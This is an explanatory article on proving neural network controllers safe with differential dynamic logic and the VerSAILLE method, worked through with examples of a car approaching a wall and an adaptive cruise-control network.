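# Proving neural network controllers safe by checking the network against a verified control envelope

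## What does it take to prove a neural controller safe?

A neural network control system is a physical system whose control decisions come from a neural network. The network might set a car's acceleration, or advise a pilot to climb or descend. Engineers call the network the controller and the physical part the plant, which they describe with differential equations. Engineers like networks because training can tune them for goals that are awkward to write as rules, such as passenger comfort, energy use or a low alarm rate. But nobody can tell from a network's weights whether all of its decisions are safe, and one bad decision in a rare situation can cause a crash.

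Formal verification means proving a property for every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tried. For a neural controller, the proof must cover both the network, which is a large numerical function, and the motion it controls, which happens in continuous time. These call for very different mathematics. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proposes a method called VerSAILLE, which uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X for the motion and a separate network verifier for the network.

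### The loop of controller and plant

The controller and the plant act on each other in a loop. Sensors measure the plant's state, the controller computes an action from the measurements, the plant moves under that action for a short time, and the sensors measure again.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. A car is at position p on a line. Its controller sets the velocity v, with immediate effect, and acts again at least every T seconds. The car must keep p positive, as if there were a wall at zero, and a negative v moves it towards the wall.

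Whether an output is safe depends on where the car is, how it moves and how long it must wait for the next decision, and a bound on the output accounts for none of these. Suppose someone proves that the network in this car never outputs less than −10 metres per second while p is between 0 and 100 metres. This doesn't help show that the car is safe. If T is one second and the car is at 5 metres, a velocity of −10 carries it through the wall. If T is a tenth of a second, the same output is harmless at 5 metres, but the car still hits the wall if it starts at half a metre.

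Proving properties of a network's inputs and outputs without modeling the physics is called open-loop verification. Well-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists ten properties of these networks. Each relates five numbers describing the aircraft's state to the five scores the system uses to pick its advisory. Proving all ten would not establish whether two aircraft can collide, because none of them describes where an aircraft goes after the advisory.

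Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the plant it controls. The usual technique is reachability analysis. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses a typical version, which alternates between two steps. The first computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from the current set of states. The second uses the differential equations to compute a set that contains every state the plant can reach over one control interval. The cycle then repeats from the new set. These sets are generally somewhat larger than the exact ones, and the excess carries into the next cycle.

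Such an analysis ends after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the car starts 10 metres from the wall and its controller always outputs −1 metre per second. Analyses over five and nine seconds both find the controller safe, but the car reaches the wall at ten seconds. Teuber and colleagues point out that in practice the time bounds are seconds rather than minutes or hours, whereas a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. Adding rounds extends the time bound but does not remove it. Proving safety for all time requires an argument that does not unroll the loop, and such an argument needs a language that can describe the whole system.

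### A notation for programs that move

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for proving properties of programs that mix discrete steps with differential equations. The programs are called hybrid programs. They have seven building blocks, which Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, and Prebet and colleagues explain along these lines:

| Program | Effect |
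|---|---|
| `x := e` | Sets x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | Sets x to an arbitrary real number |
| `?Q` | Continues if Q is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, zero included, as long as Q stays true |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β |
| `α; β` | Runs α and then β |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times, zero included |

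Most of these don't fully determine what happens next, which is unusual for a programming language. From a given starting state, a hybrid program can have one run, many runs or none. Part of the reason is ignorance, since no one knows exactly when, for example, the driver ahead will brake. Platzer adds a less obvious reason that matters more here, which is that an engineer can be vague about the controller on purpose. A model in which the car "either accelerates or brakes" is much easier to analyse than one that includes the gear, the engine speed and the passengers' comfort, and whatever one proves about the vague model also holds for every precise controller whose actions it allows.

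The plant of the example car is a short program:

`t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}`

The variable t is a clock, and the position changes at rate v. The condition after the `&`, the domain of the equation, forces the motion to stop by the time the clock reaches T, though the motion may stop earlier. The model therefore covers a controller that acts at irregular intervals of at most T.

In place of a particular controller goes a control envelope, a nondeterministic controller that permits every action proved safe in the current state. For the car it is

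`v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0)`

This program picks any velocity, then discards the run if holding that velocity for the full T seconds would bring the car to the wall. When the car is 10 metres from the wall and T is half a second, the envelope permits every velocity above −20 metres per second, so the car may stand still, drive away or approach at 15 metres per second. Prebet and colleagues recommend making envelopes as general as one can prove safe, because a single proof then covers a whole family of controllers.

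### Safe after every run

The central formula of dL is `[α]P`. It is true in a state if P holds after every run of the program α from that state. A formula that is true in all states is called valid, and validity is what KeYmaera X proves. For the car, the claim is

`T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(envelope; plant)*] p > 0`

where the words stand for the two programs above. In English: if the car starts on the right side of the wall, then however often it goes round the loop of deciding and moving, and whichever permitted velocities it picks, p is positive afterwards. "Afterwards" is stronger than it looks. Because the differential equation may stop at any instant, every instant of the drive is the end of some run, so the formula also rules out a car that passes through the wall and comes back before the next decision.

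The loop can repeat any number of times, so checking the rounds one by one would never finish. Induction gets around this with a loop invariant, a formula that is true at the start and that every round of control and motion preserves. For the car, `T > 0 ∧ p > 0` will do. The proof has to establish three things:

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** Here the initial condition is the invariant, so there is nothing to do.
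2. **One round preserves it.** Take any state with T and p positive. The envelope sets some v with p + Tv > 0. The plant then moves for some time s between 0 and T, and the new position is p + sv. If v is zero or positive, the new position is at least p, which is positive. If v is negative, the car is closest to the wall at the end of the longest possible interval, so p + sv is at least p + Tv, and the envelope's test made that positive. T never changes.
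3. **The invariant implies safety.** It contains p > 0.

That is the whole proof, and it holds for a drive of any length. No step of it mentions how many rounds have passed.

KeYmaera X reaches the same result by rewriting the formula. Its rules remove the program piece by piece. A test becomes an assumption, and a simple differential equation becomes a statement about its solution at all times. This leaves ordinary arithmetic over the real numbers, in this case that p + sv is positive whenever p > 0, p + Tv > 0 and 0 ≤ s ≤ T. Such statements are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether they are true, though the computation required grows steeply as they get more complicated. For differential equations without a convenient solution, dL has other rules that work on the equation directly without solving it.

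If a program has no runs, any claim about what holds after all of its runs is true. An envelope that forbids every action would therefore count as "safe", but that kind of safety is worthless. The example avoids this problem because v = 0 passes the test whenever p is positive, so the car always has a permitted move.

Invariants are rarely this easy to find. If the controller could set only the car's acceleration, p > 0 would no longer be an invariant. A car one metre from the wall and approaching it at 30 metres per second satisfies p > 0 but cannot avoid a crash, because stopping at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared takes over 50 metres. The invariant would have to relate distance to the square of the speed, since stopping distance grows with that square. The squared term will matter later, when a verifier has to check the network.

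### From the envelope to a test on single actions

So far the proof covers only the envelope, not the software that will control the car. We still need a way to check whether the envelope permits a specific decision made by that software. ModelPlex, a technique implemented in KeYmaera X, derives a formula for this check called the controller monitor. The formula relates the values before the decision to the values after it, which are marked with a raised plus sign.

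The derivation for the car takes a few lines. Fix an old position p, a new position p⁺ and a new velocity v⁺. Does the envelope have a run that leads from the old values to the new? Its assignment can pick any number, so let it pick v⁺. The test then demands p + Tv⁺ > 0. Nothing in the envelope touches the position, so p⁺ has to equal p. Prebet and colleagues give the full monitor as

`p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0`

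where the last part restarts the clock for the next interval. All the quantifiers and programs have gone. Anyone with the numbers can evaluate the formula: with T at half a second and the car at 10 metres, a velocity of −15 gives 10 − 7.5, which is positive, and a velocity of −25 gives 10 − 12.5, which is not.

Teuber and colleagues define a monitor as correct if, whenever it is true for a pair of old and new values, the envelope has at least one run from the old values to the new. A monitor that rejects some permitted actions is stricter than necessary but still meets this definition, and the safety proof covers every action it accepts.

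Monitors were designed for use while the system runs. The monitor sits between controller and motor, and when the controller picks an action outside the envelope, a simple fallback controller takes over. That works for any software, neural or not, but it requires a sensible fallback, and the network's flaws come to light only on the road. The same formula also permits a check before the car leaves the factory. The requirement on the network, the envelope condition, is that in every state satisfying the invariant its output satisfies the controller monitor. For the car, Prebet and colleagues write it as

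`p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0`

with p the input of the network and v⁺ its output. The differential equation has disappeared, and so has time. What is left is an open-loop property, of the sort that looked useless a few pages ago. The difference from the bound of −10 metres per second is where the property comes from: the safety proof for the loop dictated it.

The controller that crept towards the wall at 1 metre per second also violates the condition. With v⁺ = −1 the monitor becomes p − T > 0, which fails as soon as the car is within T metres of the wall. Checking the whole invariant reveals this failure without simulating the ten seconds that lead up to it.

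### What a network verifier accepts and returns

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple function to every entry. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, x), so each unit either passes a positive number through (it is on) or outputs zero (it is off). Inputs that turn on the same units go through the same multiplications by constants and additions, so the network is linear on each of many regions of its input space.

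A network with one hidden unit shows how this helps. Let T be half a second, let the hidden unit compute h = max(0, p − 2), and let the output be v⁺ = −h. Up to 2 metres, the unit is off, so the velocity is zero and the condition holds. Beyond 2 metres, v⁺ is 2 − p, and p + Tv⁺ is 0.5p + 1, which is always positive. Checking these two regions proves that the network satisfies the condition for every positive p. If the output is changed to v⁺ = −3h, p + Tv⁺ in the second region becomes 3 − 0.5p, which is zero at 6 metres and negative beyond. At 10 metres, this network sets a velocity of 24 metres per second towards the wall, causing a collision before its next decision.

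Real networks have too many on/off patterns to check each one separately. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, which gives about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. The leading verifiers instead compute upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over a range of inputs. If the bounds exclude a violation, that range needs no further checking. If they are too loose to tell, the verifier divides the range or treats a unit's on and off states as separate cases, then tries again on each part.

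A verifier takes a file with the network and a specification, usually in a format called VNN-LIB. By convention the specification describes a counterexample. To check the car, one hands over the negated envelope condition, here called the query:

`p > 0 ∧ p + Tv⁺ ≤ 0`

usually together with an upper limit on p. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the meaning of a query as a question of existence: is there an input for which all the stated constraints are true at once? The answer "unsatisfiable" means that there is none, and the network passes. Otherwise the verifier returns an input that violates the condition, say p = 10 for the faulty network above. It can also give up or run out of time, and then nothing follows either way.

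These tools now work well on queries that suit them. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning verifier settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track of the 2026 competition. For ACAS Xu, the organisers allowed a little under two minutes per property, whereas the original verification times ranged from seconds to days.

According to Teuber and colleagues, off-the-shelf verifiers expect linear inequalities, in which variables are multiplied only by constants, arranged as one list of constraints on the inputs plus a set of alternatives for the outputs. The query for the example car fits this format once T is a fixed number, but the query for a car that controls its acceleration does not, because its stopping distance contains the square of a speed. Realistic envelopes also nest their "and"s and "or"s far more deeply than this format allows. Support for nonlinear queries has begun to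 improve. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, new in 2026, can express nonlinear constraints, and the competition's secondary track included a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark. By then, Teuber and colleagues had built their own tool, NCubeV, which breaks a polynomial query into linear ones that existing verifiers can answer.

KeYmaera X proves once that every controller inside the envelope keeps the plant safe forever. A network verifier then proves that a given network stays inside the envelope wherever the invariant holds. A theorem combines the two results into a proof that the plant stays safe when that network controls it.

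## Why does a proof about the envelope carry over to the network?

One proof covers the envelope and the other covers only the network's inputs and outputs, so neither covers the system that will actually drive, in which the network sets the velocity and the plant responds. VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes) connects the two proofs by writing the network as a hybrid program too, so that one can compare the two controllers step by step. If the envelope could have taken every step that the network takes, the network can only bring the plant to states that the envelope could also reach, and KeYmaera X has already proved all of those states safe.

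### Writing the network as a program

Hybrid programs have no command that evaluates a neural network, so Teuber and colleagues build one from existing commands. They start with a controller description, a formula that relates the values a controller reads to the new values it writes. For any values the controller reads, at least one choice of new values must make the formula true. For a network, they construct a description that is true exactly when the new values are the network's outputs for the values read.

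The construction goes through the network unit by unit. Take a network for the car with one hidden unit, h = max(0, p), and the output v⁺ = −kh, where k is a fixed positive weight. The formula for the unit has one case for on and one for off:

`(p > 0 ∧ h = p) ∨ (p ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0)`

The output layer adds the equation v⁺ = −kh. Since h is neither an input nor an output of the network, the full description asserts only that some h with these properties exists. In a network this small one can eliminate h by hand, which leaves

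`(p > 0 ∧ v⁺ = −kp) ∨ (p ≤ 0 ∧ v⁺ = 0)`

A network with 300 units needs 300 such pairs of cases, but the recipe stays the same. The description then goes into a short program that Teuber and colleagues call the nondeterministic mirror:

`v⁺ := *; ?(description); v := v⁺`

The program picks any number, discards the run unless that number is the network's output, and assigns the number to v. With k = 9 and the car at 10 metres, the only remaining run sets the velocity to −90 metres per second. This multiplies by −9 indirectly, but it behaves exactly like the network and uses only what dL provides. The requirement that some choice of new values always makes the description true is needed here too, because without it a mirror might have no runs, and any safety claim about it would then hold trivially.

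The mirror gives "the system with the network in place of the envelope" an exact meaning, so that there is a formula to prove. Nobody has to execute the mirror or load it into KeYmaera X, whose proof rules suit short symbolic controllers and would be impractical for a formula with a clause for every unit.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose KeYmaera X has proved

`start → [(envelope; plant)*] safe`

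with the help of some loop invariant, and suppose the envelope has a correct controller monitor. Now give a sound verifier the network and the query `invariant ∧ ¬monitor`. If the verifier reports that no input satisfies the query, the following formula is valid as well:

`start → [(mirror; plant)*] safe`

Only the controller has changed, while the initial condition, the plant and the safety property are the same. The loop may still run any number of times, so the network's guarantee, like the envelope's, has no time limit.

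The proof is an induction over rounds, which Teuber and colleagues carry out by hand. It shows that the state satisfies the envelope's invariant after every round. Before the first round this is true because the initial condition implies the invariant, as KeYmaera X had to establish for the envelope anyway. Now take any state that satisfies the invariant and follow the network's system through one more round:

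1. The mirror picks new values and tests them, so the controller description holds. The invariant still holds too, because it concerns the old values, which the mirror has not yet overwritten.
2. The verifier found no input for which the invariant is true and the monitor false. The monitor therefore accepts the new values.
3. A correct monitor accepts only steps that the envelope can take, so the envelope has a run from the old values to the new ones.
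4. The plant moves. Both systems contain the same plant, so the envelope's system could have produced this whole round, decision and motion together.
5. KeYmaera X proved that every round of the envelope's system preserves the invariant. The state at the end of the round therefore satisfies it again.

Since the invariant implies safety, every state that the network's system reaches is safe.

The only fact about the physics used in this argument is that the plant is the same in both systems, so nobody has to solve the differential equation again or compute where the network might steer the car. It also means that only the verifier has to run again after retraining, because Teuber and colleagues analyse the hybrid system once and reuse the resulting formulas for every later network.

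The argument also works when the description does not come from a network. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) applies the theorem to a robot that approaches a wall at a velocity of 10p/(p + 10), where p is its distance from the wall. If T is one second, the distance left after a full interval is p²/(p + 10), which is never negative. A general-purpose arithmetic solver can confirm such a condition, and the theorem then guarantees safety for all time. Networks need a specialised verifier only because their descriptions are so large.

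### Why the invariant must belong to the envelope's system

The verifier checks the network only in states that satisfy the invariant. This is enough because the network cannot leave those states. In each of them it takes only actions the envelope permits, and no permitted action leads out of the invariant.

That reasoning fails if someone checks the network on a set of states that the envelope's system does not preserve. Let T be 0.1 seconds, and suppose the network always outputs −20 metres per second, which moves the car 2 metres closer to the wall in each full interval. On the set p > 5, the network satisfies the monitor because p − 2 is positive. But a car that starts at 6 metres is at 4 metres after one interval, at 2 after the next and at the wall after the third. The envelope permits the car to leave the set p > 5, so satisfying the monitor inside the set does not ensure that the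 car stays there. With the proper invariant, p > 0, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as p = 1.

The invariant removes states such as p = −1 from the query. A car that starts in front of the wall and follows the envelope never reaches p = −1, so the network's output there is irrelevant. Without the invariant, the network would have to satisfy the monitor in every state, and the one-unit network would fail for every value of k. At p = −1 the unit is off and the velocity is zero, so the car stays there, but the monitor requires it to be in front of the wall one interval later.

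Teuber and colleagues prove a slightly more general theorem, in which any formula that is true of every state the envelope's system can reach may replace the invariant. Every loop invariant is such a formula. The proof then amounts to showing that the network's system reaches only states that the envelope's system also reaches, all of which are safe.

Computer scientists call this kind of relation refinement. One program refines another if every transition it can make is also possible in the other. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) extends dL with formal rules for proving refinement between hybrid programs, and Prebet and colleagues use an implementation of the idea in KeYmaera X for a network that chooses among three discrete actions. VerSAILLE requires less than full refinement, because the mirror has to match the envelope only in states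 that satisfy the invariant.

### The one-unit network, worked through

For the network v⁺ = −k·max(0, p) and T = 0.1, the query is

`p > 0 ∧ p + 0.1·v⁺ ≤ 0`

The unit is on whenever p is positive, so v⁺ is −kp and the last inequality becomes p(1 − 0.1k) ≤ 0. Since p is positive, this holds when k is at least 10. The query therefore has no solution exactly when k is below 10, and by the theorem, those networks are safe for all time.

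With k = 12 and the car at 10 metres, the network sets a velocity of −120 metres per second, which would put the car 2 metres behind the wall after one full interval. With k = 10, the car would end the interval exactly at the wall, where p is zero. This network also fails, because p must stay positive.

When k = 9, each full interval removes nine tenths of the remaining distance, so a car that starts 10 metres from the wall is 1 metre away after the first interval, 10 centimetres away after the second, and a nanometre away after one second, but it never reaches the wall. At that point, a reachability analysis whose sets are even a nanometre too large could not rule out a collision. The envelope condition avoids this problem because it concerns a single decision, and the algebra for that decision is the same at every distance.

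The limit of 10 comes from T, since the general condition is k < 1/T. If the controller acts at least every 0.05 seconds, k may be anything below 20. If T is longer than the real interval, the verifier therefore rejects networks that would be safe in practice.

### Failing the check does not prove danger

The theorem works in one direction only. A network that passes is safe, but a network that fails may be safe too.

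Suppose every drive starts at least 10 metres from the wall, and the network computes v⁺ = 5 − 100·max(0, 5 − p). Beyond 5 metres the max term is zero, so the car drives away from the wall at 5 metres per second and never comes closer than 10 metres. But at 1 metre the network would output −395, and since p = 1 satisfies the invariant p > 0, the verifier reports a violation. The method therefore can't prove the system safe with this envelope, even though the system is safe.

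Narrowing the set of states to p ≥ 10 does not help by itself, because the envelope permits the car to leave that set. With a stricter envelope that permits only velocities of zero or more, p ≥ 10 is an invariant and the network passes. The advice to make envelopes as general as possible leaves out a trade-off. A more general envelope permits more actions in each state, but it can also let the car reach more states, and the network's actions must be permitted in all of them.

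Teuber, Lohar and Beckert discuss the same limitation for their extension of VerSAILLE to imprecise hardware. A counterexample is a real violation if it satisfies the initial condition. Otherwise it may be spurious, because a stronger invariant might have excluded it. They add that many dL proofs use the whole invariant as the initial condition, so every counterexample is then a real violation. Even then, if the envelope forbids some harmless actions, a network can violate it without causing a crash.

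### Restricting the ranges, and the price

Engineers train a network on a limited range of inputs, such as distances up to 100 metres, and have no reason to expect sensible outputs beyond it. The theorem as it stands nevertheless requires the check to cover every positive p. A range restriction lemma allows a smaller check. It adds a test to the end of each round of the model:

`(envelope; plant; ?(0 ≤ p ≤ 100))*`

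The initial condition gains the same limits. The safety proof for the original system still applies because the test only discards runs. The range is now an invariant because no run of the model leaves it. The verifier can therefore add 0 ≤ p ≤ 100 to the query and ignore other values of p.

The guarantee then covers only runs that stay within the range, and what that leaves out can be serious. Consider, again with T = 0.1, the network

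v⁺ = 10 − 2000·max(0, p − 100)

Up to 100 metres from the wall, the network outputs 10 metres per second, so the car drives away from the wall and the network passes the restricted check. A real car that starts at 50 metres and decides every tenth of a second reaches 100 metres after five seconds and 101 metres one interval later. There the network outputs −1990 metres per second, and the car goes through the wall before its next decision. This does not contradict the theorem, because the model discarded the run when the car passed 100 metres. The verifier had checked the decision that took the car out of the range, but not the one at 101 metres that sent it through the wall.

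How much the restriction matters depends on the variable. A limit on speed doesn't weaken the result if the vehicle physically can't exceed it. A limit on distance is an assumption about the drive, and someone has to justify it separately or prove it as part of the safety proof. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove it for a robot between two walls. Their envelope permits a velocity only if the robot will still be between the walls at the end of the interval. The upper limit on the distance therefore follows from the safety proof, and a network that satisfies this envelope can't take the robot out of the range.

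### Which networks the theorem covers

So far the examples have used ReLU units, but the theorem applies to any network whose controller description one can write in a suitable logic. Teuber and colleagues distinguish four classes, each of which contains the ones below it:

| Class of network | Functions that make up each activation | Example | Can an algorithm always decide the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
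| Piecewise Noetherian | Noetherian functions | Sigmoid | Unknown for sigmoid |
| Piecewise polynomial | Polynomials | x² | Yes |
| Piecewise linear | Linear functions | Leaky ReLU | Yes |
| ReLU | 0 and x | max(0, x) | Yes |

"Piecewise" means the activation function may switch between finitely many formulas depending on its input, as ReLU does. The Noetherian functions are a large family of smooth functions. A function is Noetherian if it is a polynomial combination of finitely many analytic functions whose derivatives are all polynomials in the variables and those same functions.

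The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) needs a list of only one function, because its derivative is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The arctangent needs two functions, itself and its derivative 1/(1 + x²), whose own derivative is −2x times the square of 1/(1 + x²). Most activation functions in common use pass this test, including the hyperbolic tangent and GELU. Softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, also passes, but one can leave it out of a network that only picks the highest score, because it does not change the order of the scores.

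The theorem works the same way outside the ReLU class, as a sigmoid network for the car shows. The network's output is v⁺ = 10 − 20σ(2p), again with T = 0.1, and the monitor requires p + 1 − 2σ(2p) to be positive. This expression is zero at p = 0, and its derivative, (1 − 2σ(2p))², is positive for every positive p, so the expression is also positive for every positive p. The query therefore has no solution, and the car is safe for all time.

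That proof relied on a piece of calculus that happened to suit one unit. Networks with polynomial pieces don't need a special argument like this, because the network's description, the invariant and the monitor are all formulas of ordinary real arithmetic, which is decidable. However, the standard procedure's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and a direct encoding has a variable for every unit.

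For sigmoid networks, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that this question is equivalent to one that Alfred Tarski posed and that has been open since the 1950s, which is whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that one can if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is a statement in number theory about which algebraic equations numbers and their exponentials can satisfy. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, derive the same conclusion from an explicit set of axioms, but they also assume the conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) describes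 it as "widely open".

This limits what a verifier can guarantee in general, but the safety proof still goes through whenever a sound tool reports that a sigmoid network has no violating input. In some cases, a tool can also be guaranteed to answer. *Verisig* (2018), which presents a closed-loop verifier for sigmoid networks, proves that questions about which outputs a network can reach are decidable for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. For deeper networks, an algorithm can always answer a version of the query in which every constraint is relaxed by a small amount. The relaxed query is easier to satisfy, so if it has no solution, neither does the original, and the network passes. If the relaxed query has a solution, the original may still have none.

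Teuber and colleagues implemented the check for ReLU networks only, and all the controllers in their case studies belong to that class.

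## What must a cruise-control network satisfy, and did trained networks satisfy it?

Teuber and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as their running example. The controller must keep a car at a safe distance from the car in front while pursuing softer goals such as a smooth ride. The car near the wall could change its velocity instantly, but a car with momentum can't, so the condition on its controller contains squared terms.

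Two cars drive in one lane. The front car keeps a constant speed, and the network sets the acceleration of the car behind it at least every T seconds. Let p be the gap between the cars and v the rate at which the gap changes, so that v is negative while the gap closes. Between decisions the plant follows

`p′ = v, v′ = a`

A positive a means the rear car slows down, and a = +B is full braking. Teuber and colleagues use this sign convention in their constraints but the opposite one in their plant equation. The cars have not collided as long as p > 0.

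### The invariant comes from the stopping distance

Suppose the gap is closing and the rear car brakes fully. The closing speed |v| falls to zero after |v|/B seconds, and its average over that time is |v|/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/2B. If the gap is smaller than this, no controller can prevent a crash, so the invariant is

`p > 0 ∧ 2Bp ≥ v²`

Teuber and colleagues also use this formula as the initial condition, so no counterexample is spurious here.

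The formula lets the cars touch in one boundary case. If p is exactly v²/2B and the gap is closing, full braking matches the rear car's speed to the front car's only at p = 0, where they touch. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict inequality for the same benchmark, which excludes this case. The reasoning below also assumes 2Bp > v².

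### Which accelerations preserve the invariant

The invariant holds as long as the margin, 2Bp − v², is positive. Under a constant acceleration a, the margin changes at the rate 2Bv − 2va = 2v(B − a). Since a is never larger than B, the margin shrinks while the gap closes and grows while the gap opens.

Under full braking, a equals B and the margin stays constant. The envelope therefore permits full braking without any test in every state that satisfies the invariant, so the controller always has at least one permitted action.

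If the car coasts, a is zero and v stays the same. While the gap closes, the margin is smallest at the end of the longest possible interval, which gives the test

`2B(p + Tv) > v²`

For any other acceleration, the gap after T seconds is p + Tv + T²a/2 and its rate of change is v + Ta. The corresponding test is

`2B(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)²`

This test checks only the end of the interval, so it can miss a collision that happens earlier. Let T be 0.1 seconds and B be 100 metres per second squared. Suppose the gap is 2 centimetres and closing at 1.5 metres per second, and the controller picks a = 40. The test is true because after a full interval the gap would be 7 centimetres and opening. But the gap would keep closing for the first 0.0375 seconds and shrink by 2.8 centimetres in that time, which is more than the 2 centimetres available, so the cars collide during the interval.

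The envelope therefore has a further condition for these accelerations:

`v + Ta < 0 ∨ v > 0 ∨ v² < 2ap`

If the gap is still closing after T seconds, the margin is smallest at the end of the interval, which the first test already checks. If the gap was opening at the start, the margin can fall below its starting value only after the gap begins to close again, so the end is again the point to check. The last alternative covers a gap that turns from closing to opening within the interval, and it requires the gap to be longer than v²/2a, the distance the car needs when it brakes at a.

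Putting the options together gives the controller monitor. The experiments limit a to the range from −B to B, so the monitor is

`a = B`
`∨ (a = 0 ∧ 2B(p + Tv) > v²)`
`∨ (−B ≤ a ≤ B ∧ 2B(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)² ∧ (v + Ta < 0 ∨ v > 0 ∨ v² < 2ap))`

The network's output a must satisfy this formula in every state of the invariant.

### One state by hand

We keep T = 0.1 and B = 100, the values that Teuber and colleagues use. The braking is more than ten times as strong as a road car's, so all distances are unrealistically short. Suppose the gap is 5 metres and closes at 25 metres per second, so p = 5 and v = −25.

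The stopping distance is 25²/200, or 3.125 metres. This is less than 5, so the state is inside the invariant and the network has to choose a permitted action.

Coasting for a tenth of a second would reduce the gap to 2.5 metres, while the stopping distance would still be 3.125 metres. The envelope forbids coasting here because even if the car braked fully from then on, it would hit the front car at about 11 metres per second.

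For any other acceleration, the gap after a tenth of a second is 2.5 + 0.005a and its rate of change is −25 + 0.1a. The test becomes

`200(2.5 + 0.005a) > (−25 + 0.1a)²`

Multiplying out gives 500 + a > 625 − 5a + 0.01a², which simplifies to

`a² − 600a + 12,500 < 0`

This is true when a is between the roots, about 21.6 and 578.4. The upper root is far beyond full braking, so the network must choose a value of a above about 21.6. The further condition holds automatically, because even full braking leaves the gap closing at 15 metres per second after one interval.

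### The query for the verifier

Even for cruise control, one of the simplest driving tasks, the query is nonlinear. The invariant contains v², and the monitor multiplies the network's output by its inputs, both in 2ap and in the expansion of (v + Ta)². The monitor also nests an "or" inside an "and" inside another "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore used NCubeV to check the query.

The check covered gaps of up to 100 metres and values of v between −200 and 200. The limit on v excludes no states that the invariant allows, because the invariant keeps |v| below about 141 metres per second at any gap up to 100 metres. The limit on the gap does exclude drives in which the rear car falls more than 100 metres behind.

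The model's assumption that the front car never brakes matters more in practice. When both cars drive at the same speed, v is zero, and the invariant allows a gap of a few centimetres, which is safe only under that assumption. Prebet and colleagues let the front car brake and compare where the two cars would stop. Suppose both drive at 30 metres per second, the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car can rely on only 5. The front car needs about 56 metres to stop and the rear car needs 90, so the rear car must keep a gap of about 34 metres. A network that passes the simpler check could still let the car follow far too closely for a real road.

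### What the trained networks did

Teuber and colleagues trained two ReLU networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. The smaller network, ACC, has two layers of 64 units, and the larger, ACC_Large, has four. Checking a network took 47 to 300 seconds on a laptop processor, depending on the network and how closely NCubeV approximated the squares.

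ACC_Large failed because it chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. One crash resulted from a wrong decision near the state worked through above, with a gap of about 5 metres closing at about 25 metres per second.

A network that decides badly on a small share of inputs can fail on a much larger share of drives, since each drive passes through many states and one bad decision is enough. Kresse and colleagues simulated 1,000 drives with the four-layer network from the 2024 study, and 12.7% of them ended in a collision.

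Such failures are unsurprising given the rewards. In the version of the task that Kresse and colleagues describe, each step adds up to 10 points for gentle control, and a collision subtracts 2,000, the most that 200 steps can earn. This penalty strongly discourages frequent crashes, but a rare crash barely changes the average reward, while the envelope condition allows no exceptions.

### Retraining from the counterexample regions

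When a network fails a check, NCubeV can list every counterexample region, not just a single bad input. Each region is a polytope of inputs that contains a violation of the query and on which the network is a single linear map. Teuber and colleagues used this list to retrain ACC_Large. They started about 13% of the new training runs inside the counterexample regions, so that training covered the situations the network handled badly far more often than before. They chose this share because it worked best among those they tried.

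After two rounds of this, the network was safe except at gaps below 8 centimetres, with v between −2 and 0.1 metres per second. NCubeV certified it everywhere else in the range. The remaining region is about four millionths of the input range, so random testing would almost never find it.

The region is small, but it can't be ignored, because the envelope permits a car to come within 8 centimetres of the one in front. Teuber and colleagues propose a fallback controller that applies the emergency brake there. The envelope permits full braking in every state of the invariant, so the network and the fallback together satisfy the condition throughout the range. The guarantee of safety for trips of any length applies to this combination, not the network alone.

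### Choosing what to train on

Training on counterexamples is common, but it is not obvious which counterexamples to sample in each round, or how many (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025, *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*). A complete list of regions helps in choosing samples, but Teuber and colleagues still had to find the right number by trial and error.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) offers separate evidence that enumerating counterexamples helps. It trains networks to serve as safety certificates, which mark out a set of states that the system can be kept inside. VerSAILLE instead gets such a set from the dL proof. Training on enumerated counterexamples converged faster on all the benchmarks and generally produced larger certified sets, with the biggest gains on the more complex tasks. The final proof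 still came from a separate verification run, as it does with NCubeV.

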